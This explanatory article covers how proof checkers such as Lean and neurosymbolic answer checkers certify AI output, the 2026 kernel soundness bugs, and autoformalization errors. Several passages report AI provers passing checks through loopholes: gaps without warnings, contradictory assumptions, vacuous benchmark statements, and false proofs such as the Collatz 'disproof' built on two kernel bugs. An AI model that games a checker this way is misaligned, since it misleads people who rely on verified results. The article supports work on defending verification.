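*FOL-Proof* (2026) compares a language model's translation of a sentence into logic with readings of the sentence that a separate program derives by linguistic analysis. The method certifies the translation if it is logically equivalent to one of these readings, and can abstain when the comparison is inconclusive. It assumes that a person would accept each derived reading as a meaning of the sentence, so an incorrect reading can lead it to certify an incorrect translation.

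The rules themselves may be incomplete. AWS's documentation gives a sample rule for parental leave that works like rule 1 above but has no counterpart to rule 2. Rule 1 alone never denies anyone leave. If a language model told an employee with eight months' service that she could take leave, the solver would find that answer compatible with the rules, though not proved by them. It could never prove the correct answer, that she can't take leave.

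Exceptions also cause translation errors. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions. The system turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, which contradicted a later rule granting refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that she could have a refund, the service reported that her situation was impossible and returned the two contradictory rules.

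After the researchers spent several hours correcting the rules by hand, the system approved none of the 18 wrong answers, down from 2, and 20 of the 44 right ones, up from 11. The sample is small, however, and a checker that accepts 15% of wrong answers would still accept none of 18 about one time in twenty. The researchers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

Some gaps come from the policy itself rather than its translation. Ryanair's policy is unclear about whether passengers who fly after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund, so only the airline can decide which formula is right. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses disagreement between translations to find such ambiguities in medical device requirements, so that people can reword them.

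Leaving common knowledge unstated also causes errors. Feng and colleagues write that their system would have reported a contradiction if a step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". With the premise they give, it would not have, because that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and a boy of 14 meets both conditions. Ruling out "at most 15" takes a further premise, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. People assume this without noticing, but the solver uses only the formulas it is given. Without such premises, the system misses errors and rejects good answers, but letting a model supply them can introduce false premises.

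Finally, an answer may contain claims that the variables cannot express. If the chatbot had told an employee who met all three conditions, "Yes, and you'll get full pay", the solver could prove the "yes" but could not check the claim about pay, because the policy has no variable for it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service lists the passages it could not translate, and AWS advises customers to treat them as a warning. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) describes a system for documents that can only partly be translated into logic. A language model evaluates the conditions left in prose, and the solver handles the rest. This lets the check cover more of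 the document, but its verdict depends on the model's judgement of those conditions as well as on the translation.

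## How proof checkers accept a proof, and which parts must be trusted

A solver has to find an answer by its own search, and it usually can't prove a theorem about all numbers or all surfaces. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a language model writes the proof, and the software checks it.

### From a written proof to a term

Here is a Lean theorem about the burglary, with its proof:

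```
theorem alarm_rang (A C : Prop) (a : A) (h : A → C) : C :=
  h a
```

The first line states the theorem. A and C can be any two statements (`Prop` is short for "proposition"), such as "the burglar came in by the front door" and "the alarm rang". Here `a` is a proof of A, `h` is a proof of "if A, then C", and the C after the last colon is the conclusion. The second line is the proof.

Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". Statements are types too, and an expression whose type is a statement is a proof of that statement. A proof of "if A, then C" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of C. If `h` is such a function and `a` is a proof of A, then applying `h` to `a`, written `h a`, should give a proof of C.

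Lean's kernel makes the final check by comparing types. The function `h` takes a proof of A, and `a` is one, so `h a` has type C. This matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the second line were just `a`, its type would be A instead of C, and Lean would report an error.

Long proofs are hard to write in this form, so people mostly use *tactics*, which are commands that build the expression for them. In the example, the tactic `apply h` reduces proving C to proving A, and `exact a` completes the proof. Together they produce the same `h a`. Other tactics search a library for useful theorems or do algebra. All tactics must end with a finished expression, called a *proof term*, which the kernel checks.

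Checking a term can involve calculation. The standard proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is `rfl`, which proves only that a thing equals itself. The kernel accepts this proof because it evaluates 2 + 2 and gets 4.

The kernel also processes definitions. A user can define a new kind of data, such as a list or a tree, by listing the ways to build one. The kernel then generates a matching induction rule, much like the one for numbers in Peano arithmetic. This step requires care, because a rule that is slightly too strong can make false statements provable.

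### Why the proof can come from anywhere

A proof term contains every step, so the kernel can check it regardless of who or what wrote it. Lean's reference manual points out that a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the system's soundness. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. Refutation certificates protect against solver bugs in the same way. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the kernel as having only the machinery that Lean's logic requires.

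The kernel checks proofs relative to axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms state that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that an element can be chosen from any collection known to be nonempty, and that elements which a definition treats as equivalent become equal when they are grouped together. Users can add any axiom, including a false one, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from it, as in the earlier example of Peano arithmetic with a false axiom.

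In Lean, mathematicians write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is still missing, so that they can outline a long argument and fill the gaps later. Lean then inserts an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any statement, and normally displays a warning.

In 2025 some unproved results from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, counted as proved because a bug in one of Lean's search tactics left gaps in the proofs without a warning. The kernel had checked the terms correctly, but a list of their axioms would have shown that they relied on the placeholder axiom that filled those gaps.

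### Lean's four levels of checking

Lean's manual sets out four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this theorem's own proof. | The imported files contain no gaps or false axioms. |
| Axiom list | No gap or extra axiom lies anywhere behind the theorem. | Nobody has bypassed the kernel. |
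| lean4checker | The kernel accepts every stored proof when it checks them all again. | The stored files are well formed, and nobody has changed the meaning of the statement. |
| comparator | The theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement, and a second kernel can check the proof too. | The trusted copy is right, the isolation works, and the kernels don't all fail at once. |

The check marks can appear beside a theorem whose own proof is complete but uses an earlier theorem whose proof contains `sorry`. To find such gaps, the user types `#print axioms` and the theorem's name. The resulting list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

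The third and fourth checks exist because Lean is also a programming language. Tactics are programs that run while Lean processes a file. They can store a theorem without sending it to the kernel, redefine notation so that a statement no longer means what it appears to mean, or tamper with other files on the computer.

How much these risks matter depends on where the proof came from. The Lean manual calls a proof attempt *honest* if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and *malicious* if it is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and currently recommends always using comparator when a proof might be malicious.

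A program that tries many proofs and keeps whatever Lean accepts can find a loophole without any intent to deceive. In December 2025, Patel (2025) reported on Lean's discussion forum that some AI-written solutions, including some by Claude Opus 4.5, contained no `sorry` and compiled, but failed a stricter checker called SafeVerify. Later that month, Rute (2025) wrote there that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far, though they might do so more often. An exploit could be as simple as adding contradictory assumptions before the theorem.

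Comparator makes many such tricks harder. Rute had called for an official, secure checker in May 2025, and Lean's developers later built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the person who wants the proof writes the theorem in one file, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party submits a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator processes each file in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the file's code can do, and exports the results in a plain format. It then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof.

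Comparing the definitions matters because the submitted file could, for example, redefine "prime" to make the theorem easy to prove without changing its wording. Comparator can't check whether the original statement was the intended one.

Comparator also can't check whether an answer to an open-ended question is acceptable. Suppose the challenge is to replace a blank with "true" or "false" and then prove that a conjecture is equivalent to the answer. A solver could fill the blank with the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so according to its documentation, any challenge that leaves a definition blank should get a further check, possibly by a person.

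### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Some proofs depend on calculations that would take the kernel a long time. Lean lets users compile such a calculation, run it as ordinary machine code and add the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but users must then trust the compiler and every library function that has a separate compiled version. Other kernels can't repeat the check because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

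*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the risk. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Anthropic has announced a Lean version of 13 million lines. Trail of Bits found a "proof" that fits on one screen and also gets the blue check marks.

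While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company found a function for cutting up text that gave two different results for the same input. Its definition in Lean gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Both results had proofs, and this contradiction made it possible to prove any statement in Lean, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug. The axiom list showed a fourth axiom, which Lean had added for the compiled calculation, and comparator would have rejected the proof for using it. Lean's developers corrected the mismatch within five days.

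An axiom list is less informative when an extra axiom is legitimate, such as a known theorem that is too hard to reprove in Lean. Rute's rule of thumb is that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

### Bugs in the kernel itself

Kernels have bugs too. Rocq's kernel has many interacting features, and periodic news of soundness bugs in it was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel, according to *Lean4Lean (2024)*, a paper on a second checker for Lean. Researchers have since used Claude to find seven more bugs in Rocq's kernel. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel to make it faster, and the published version of *Lean4Lean* reports that these changes introduced some soundness bugs.

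In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several more bugs. On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let the kernel accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is always false, from which every other statement follows. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator was unaffected because it keeps such programs out of the kernel's process.

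The next bug did get past comparator. It came to light through an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in Rust.

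*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian excerpts the developers' account, describes a bug in how Lean's kernel handled *nested* data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To generate the induction rule for such a type, the kernel builds a temporary helper type. If nothing else in a definition used one of its parameters, that parameter disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. Lean checks this before a definition reaches the kernel, but a program can bypass that check by sending its definition to the kernel directly.

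Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version that checked the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It did not confirm that an expression picking one component out of a structured value named the right type. The "disproof" exploited this bug with an expression placed in the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day, with advice to update nanoda as well (Lean, 2026). Someone had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen that report. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggests another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

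On 10 August, Lean (2026) published notes on further fixes and marked one more soundness bug as affecting users of comparator. On 21 August, Lean (2026) released fixes for three bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

One flaw was in how the kernel stored comparisons. Its equality test sometimes fails on expressions that are equal, which is normally safe because it only makes the kernel reject valid proofs. But the kernel also stored successful comparisons, and after matching x with y and y with z, it treated x and z as equal even if comparing them directly would have failed. The result then depended on earlier comparisons, and a carefully built definition used this to produce an induction rule that contradicted itself.

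Another bug was in how Lean manages memory. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a malicious input could push an object's count past its maximum and corrupt the object, which could also lead to a proof of `False`.

According to Lean's September release notes (Lean, 2026), all three bugs require deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs would be very unlikely to trigger one. The kernel's false acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on who or what wrote the proofs. It could be practically zero for honest work and much higher for the output of a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept.

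### Checking with a second kernel

The obvious safeguard is to run a different kernel on the same proof. The record of nanoda in the summer of 2026 is mixed.

| Bug in Lean's kernel | What nanoda did with a false proof that exploited it |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | A week-old version accepted it because of a different bug. |
| Remembered comparisons | It rejected the proof. |
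| Misjudging whether an expression is a statement | It accepted the proof too. |
| Overflowing memory counter | The bug did not affect it. |

Two kernels that failed at random would seldom fail on the same proof, but someone trying to get a false proof past both can look for one bug in each. The Collatz "disproof" worked this way, using one bug to hide an expression from the first kernel and another to get it past the second. Finding two bugs still takes more work than finding one, and the false proof stops working once the developers of either kernel fix their bug.

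Breitner's Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean kernels, encourages people to write more kernels and test them all on the same proofs. In February 2026 Breitner (2026) listed five checkers. By late November Lean's results page had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another. The languages used included COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel classified all 247 correctly, and nanoda rejected every invalid proof but declined to process two of the valid ones.

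A perfect score shows only that a kernel resists the tricks already in the test suite. Breitner reported in February that the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean had each passed all the tests in some version, yet the bugs described above became known in July and August.

Lean4Lean is a kernel written in Lean, and its developers aim to prove, also in Lean, that it works correctly. According to Lean's page on it, the program derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", which the developers' verification up to then had not ruled out. In the arena it rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but also seven valid ones, including a very large proof about the equations of fluid flow.

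Even a complete proof that a Lean kernel is correct would have to rest on something outside Lean, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Mario Carneiro, who develops Lean4Lean, has proved that Lean's logic is consistent provided that standard set theory remains consistent when one adds certain very large infinite sets. Most specialists would accept that assumption, and the bugs of 2026 don't cast doubt on it, because they were errors in programs meant to implement the logic.

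### How much belongs in a kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the false disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic). He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but the question in his title is fair. Isabelle and its relative HOL Light have kernels with a few basic rules of logic, and HOL Light's is only a few hundred lines long. When a user defines a new data type or a recursive function, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler parts and proves that it behaves as it should. If that code contains a mistake, the kernel rejects the resulting proof, and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem.

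In Lean and Rocq, the kernel itself handles such definitions and calculates with them. This keeps proofs short, because the kernel can evaluate a function directly instead of checking a separate inference for every step. It also suits people who want to write a program and prove things about it in the same language.

The errors found in 2026 support Paulson's concern. *Lean4Lean* had named three features that developers added to the Lean 4 kernel for speed: arithmetic with very large numbers, nested data types, and a built-in way to pick a component out of a structured value. Errors involving all three needed fixing that summer. The false disproof exploited the handling of nested types, one of Selsam's bugs involved picking out components, and Lean had to stop using old versions of an arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases. A smaller kernel would not have prevented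 the memory counter from overflowing, because the counter was in the software that runs every Lean program.

Lean's developers have kept the features and added safeguards. The kernel now checks the induction rules it generates, which it previously installed unchecked, and it does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit. The extra checks make the kernel longer, but a mistake in one of them is more likely to block a valid proof than to accept an invalid one.

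## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a kernel with no bugs checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement that comes with it. A person or, increasingly, a language model writes that statement, and it may differ from the intended theorem. Researchers call machine translation of ordinary text into a formal language *autoformalization*, and they call a formal statement *faithful* if it means the same as the text.

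### Three ways to state the wrong theorem

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this definition without a warning, but the statement is false. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, while Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

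This mistake could lead to a bogus refutation of Fermat's theorem. A model that tried to prove or refute the formal statement could refute it in one line, and Lean would rightly accept the refutation because the statement as written is false. The mistake can't lead to a bogus proof, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean if the kernel works.

Other mistakes make a statement much too easy to prove. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the theorem is called *vacuous*. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a vacuous theorem from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite sequence of the letters a and b that repeats every N letters and no sooner. The Lean version expresses "no sooner" as the condition that no number smaller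 than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean 0 is a period of every sequence and the assumptions contradict each other. A model derived the contradiction in a few lines, which gave it a valid proof without solving the original problem. The condition should have covered only positive numbers smaller than N.

The third mistake comes from how Lean does arithmetic. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so subtracting one natural number from another returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative (2 − 3 = 0). Dividing by 0 and taking the square root of a negative number also give 0.

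Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used Lean's rule that natural-number subtraction stops at 0 to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The intended claim is that every even number n from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes p and q. Instead of p + q = n, the Lean version requires p + q − n = 0. The two conditions are equivalent for ordinary integers, but in Lean 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 up. Six kernel checks accepted the proof. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, it gave the right sum only for 6. Comparator doesn't help here, because the trusted copy of the statement contained the flaw.

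The same rule can make a true claim unprovable. One problem is to find the whole number t from 1 to 6 for which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2. With Lean's natural numbers, though, 4 − 24 = 0, so the expression equals 180 at t = 2, and the formal statement that 2 is the solution is false.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults and ran them on five benchmarks, sets of problems that developers use to measure how well their models prove theorems. They examined 13 versions, counting ports and corrected editions separately, with 10,318 problems in total.

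Most of the checkers look for operations that Lean may treat differently from how a textbook does. If a statement subtracts one natural number from another, for instance, the checker tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that the result can't be negative, and reports a finding only if the proof fails. Similar checkers cover division, remainders, square roots and logarithms. Another reports variables that a statement introduces but never uses, which often means that part of the problem is missing.

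Three checkers look for more serious faults. One tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, looking for a case that meets the assumptions but not the conclusion. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. The third reports axioms in the problem file, because a model can cite an axiom instead of proving anything.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
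|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (school to undergraduate) | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F (olympiad level) | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench (competitions and textbooks) | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The last column counts findings that a program could confirm, such as counterexamples. The paper's rows add up to 398, the total given in its abstract, though one later passage says 399. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file spoils the problem as a test, even if the axiom is true. The paper's example, that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1.

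The true share of faulty statements could be lower or higher than the 47% obtained by dividing 4,833 findings by 10,318 problems. The total counts many problems more than once, since two of the miniF2F versions contain exactly the same statements and one FormalMath version is a selection from the other. One statement can also set off several checkers. A checker may raise a false alarm when the condition it checks for holds but it can't find the proof. Of 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers examined by hand, 13 were false alarms. The checkers also miss faults that don't affect the arithmetic. For example, one olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality.

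Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended, by contrast, raise scores. People had already repaired many of these in ProofNet, and the models the researchers tested scored lower on the repaired edition. Faults of both kinds in one benchmark can partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

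Even specialists can misjudge whether a difference matters. The paper's first example of a missing assumption is an exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space. The exercise asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs it. But such a subspace exists in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

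### What OpenAI's Lean code states

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, many of them with Lean code. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that the problems were treated as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had time to examine the solutions. The implicit justification, he writes, was that the results are true as long as each Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

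In about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The figure of 290 comes from Buzzard's Xena post, which earlier gives the share of papers with Lean code as around 45%, which would be about 325. OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that the company released the papers while some translations were still incomplete. For example, paper 194 is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but which is not the full conjecture.

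For the remaining papers, someone still has to compare the two statements. Buzzard has no reason to think they will differ, but in many cases nobody has checked.

How hard it is to check a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. Anyone who knows Lean can read the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because it uses only basic notions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose definitions human experts have checked. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of further definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

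The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, including a few exceptional ones called sporadic groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. However, a mistake that made the list too inclusive would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against such a mistake.

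### The theorem and the written argument

A Lean statement can match a paper's theorem exactly while the Lean proof differs from the paper's proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that in such cases readers can learn nothing about the written proof from Lean's acceptance.

They start with a small theorem. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this "proof" and asked for a Lean version:

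p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative.

Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the theorem follows from it immediately. The model found this factorization and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a "translation" of the argument might think the argument was right.

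This can happen whenever the only test of success is that Lean accepts the result. The model revises its proof until it passes, with no reward for keeping the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the model has to abandon it to pass.

Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They compared the paper with its Lean code and found two places where the arguments differ.

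In the first, the paper recovers an unknown function from its rate of change F in a fixed direction. To control m derivatives of the function, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the Lean proof needs m + 5. Both proofs split F into waves and add up bounds on their contributions. In the paper, a wave of frequency k contributes at most a constant times 1/|k|³. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite, and the paper's estimate looks right. The Lean proof establishes only the weaker estimate, using the extra derivative to get 1/|k|⁴, which makes the sum converge faster.

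Second, the two proofs bound a pressure term differently. Both use their bound to show that two solutions must coincide. The paper's bound depends on the local size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and comes from a different chain of inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and they grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they dispute that it also certifies the written argument. They are right, and the distinction matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives or learn its method, though it does not affect whether the solutions blow up. OpenAI's own claim for the code is also fairly modest. It describes the code as formalizations of the paper's "results"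 and does not mention its proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solution, and then states something trivial about 1/(n + 1). The statement makes sense only if such an n exists, and no program can decide this for every equation. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean will accept a careless translation even when n doesn't exist. The risk is real, but it is a weak argument against AI translation in particular, because human translators can't settle every such case either. Both can avoid the error by explicitly assuming that n exists.

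### Testing whether a translation is faithful

One common test is to have a model translate the Lean statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. This second translation can also be wrong. A model might well describe Buzzard's two lines as "Fermat's Last Theorem" because they look like it, which would hide the mistake with zero. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone must still establish that the new prose matches the Lean code.

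Alternatively, a model can read the informal statement and its formal version and judge whether they agree. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 200 definitions and statements from graduate textbooks, each with a Lean translation that compiles, and on two earlier benchmarks with easier mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the judges.

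| Judge | ConsistencyCheck (easier) | CriticLeanBench (easier) | Graduate definitions | Graduate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| CriticLean 32B | 82.6 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| CriticLean 14B | 81.7 | 84.4 | 68.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the judges did worse on the graduate texts, but GPT-5.2 did better on the definitions, perhaps because its instructions included examples from the same collection of textbooks. Patel and colleagues then used CriticLean 32B to rate translations of the whole collection. According to its verdicts, the best systems produced correct Lean code for 9.8% of statements and 16.7% of definitions. The judge's errors affect these figures, since a quarter of its verdicts on graduate statements were wrong.

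When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for specific types of error, the models raised many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 30% of its reports were correct. A person could use its reports to decide which statements to read first.

A single verdict also doesn't show where a translation goes wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks models to match each phrase of the text with the corresponding piece of Lean code and label each match as faithful or not. In one example, a textbook states a theorem for vector spaces over the real or complex numbers, a convention it explains earlier in the book. The Lean version in ProofNet covers only the complex numbers. ProofNet included it as a correct reference translation, but experts later rejected it. Matching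 the phrases shows that the restriction to complex numbers is the only error.

Human annotators marked 4,982 such matches in 460 items, of which 296 had at least one defect. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at finding defects, found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more. In another test, the researchers withheld the surrounding text, so 85 items had more than one reasonable reading and couldn't be judged. The best model recognized this in only 28.2% of them and otherwise gave an answer that the available text couldn't support.

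If an expert has already written a correct Lean version, a program can check a new translation by trying to prove that the two statements imply each other. But any two theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other. By this standard, 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful test has to limit which proofs of equivalence it allows, but if the limits are too tight, it will reject good translations that are worded differently.

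*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) deals with this by splitting the expert's theorem into simpler consequences, called shadows, which together must imply the theorem. For example, "if A, then B and C" has the shadows "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". The researchers prepare proofs of each shadow from the theorem and of the theorem from the shadows, then replace the theorem with the new translation in these proofs. If the translation leaves out C, the proof of the second shadow fails. If it adds an unwanted conclusion D, the proof of the translation from the shadows fails, because the shadows don't imply D.

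The best system's code compiled for 61.8% of 178 postgraduate and research-level problems but passed this test for only 11.2%. The test agreed with expert judgements 98.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for an earlier equivalence test called BEq+ and 17.8% for accepting whatever compiles. The test works only where a correct Lean version already exists, so it can measure how good a translation system is but can't check the translation of a new theorem. The reference versions can also be wrong, and Han and colleagues withdrew one problem for this reason.

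Trying to prove a statement can also expose a bad translation. If a hard problem turns out to have a trivial proof, the formal statement is probably too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, an AI system, solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the easy proof appeared.

A stuck proof can also be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to help write about 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning. Three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI. One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve, although the curve could rise above the rectangle. The AI kept leaving `sorry` in place of a proof and proposing larger and larger changes to the surrounding code.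 A person eventually found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays stuck, and having a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

Lean prevented a false result here because the AI never proved the three statements. If a statement had been true but different from the one in the textbook, Lean would not have revealed the difference.

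The error may also be in the source. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) translates a standard textbook lemma about reconstructing random noise from measurements. One step of the lemma's proof needed a condition that the book doesn't mention. The lemma holds with probability one, although its wording suggests that it holds in every possible case. The most literal translation would therefore have been unprovable, and the researchers had to decide how to repair the lemma.

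Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, announced in the spring of 2026, shows what can happen when AI models do most of the reviewing. The company reported 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined them. One, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

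### Programs with proofs of correctness

Programmers also use Lean to prove that a program meets its *specification*, a formal description of what it should do. A specification can be wrong in all the ways described above, and it can also leave things out.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, together with proofs that it is correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. Users clearly want this guarantee, but it would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. It also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, while an attacker can send it any file.

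*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes using Claude to attack the program. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude then ran the program about 105 million times on deliberately damaged or unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive, since the original zlib has had such errors for decades. It found two faults elsewhere.

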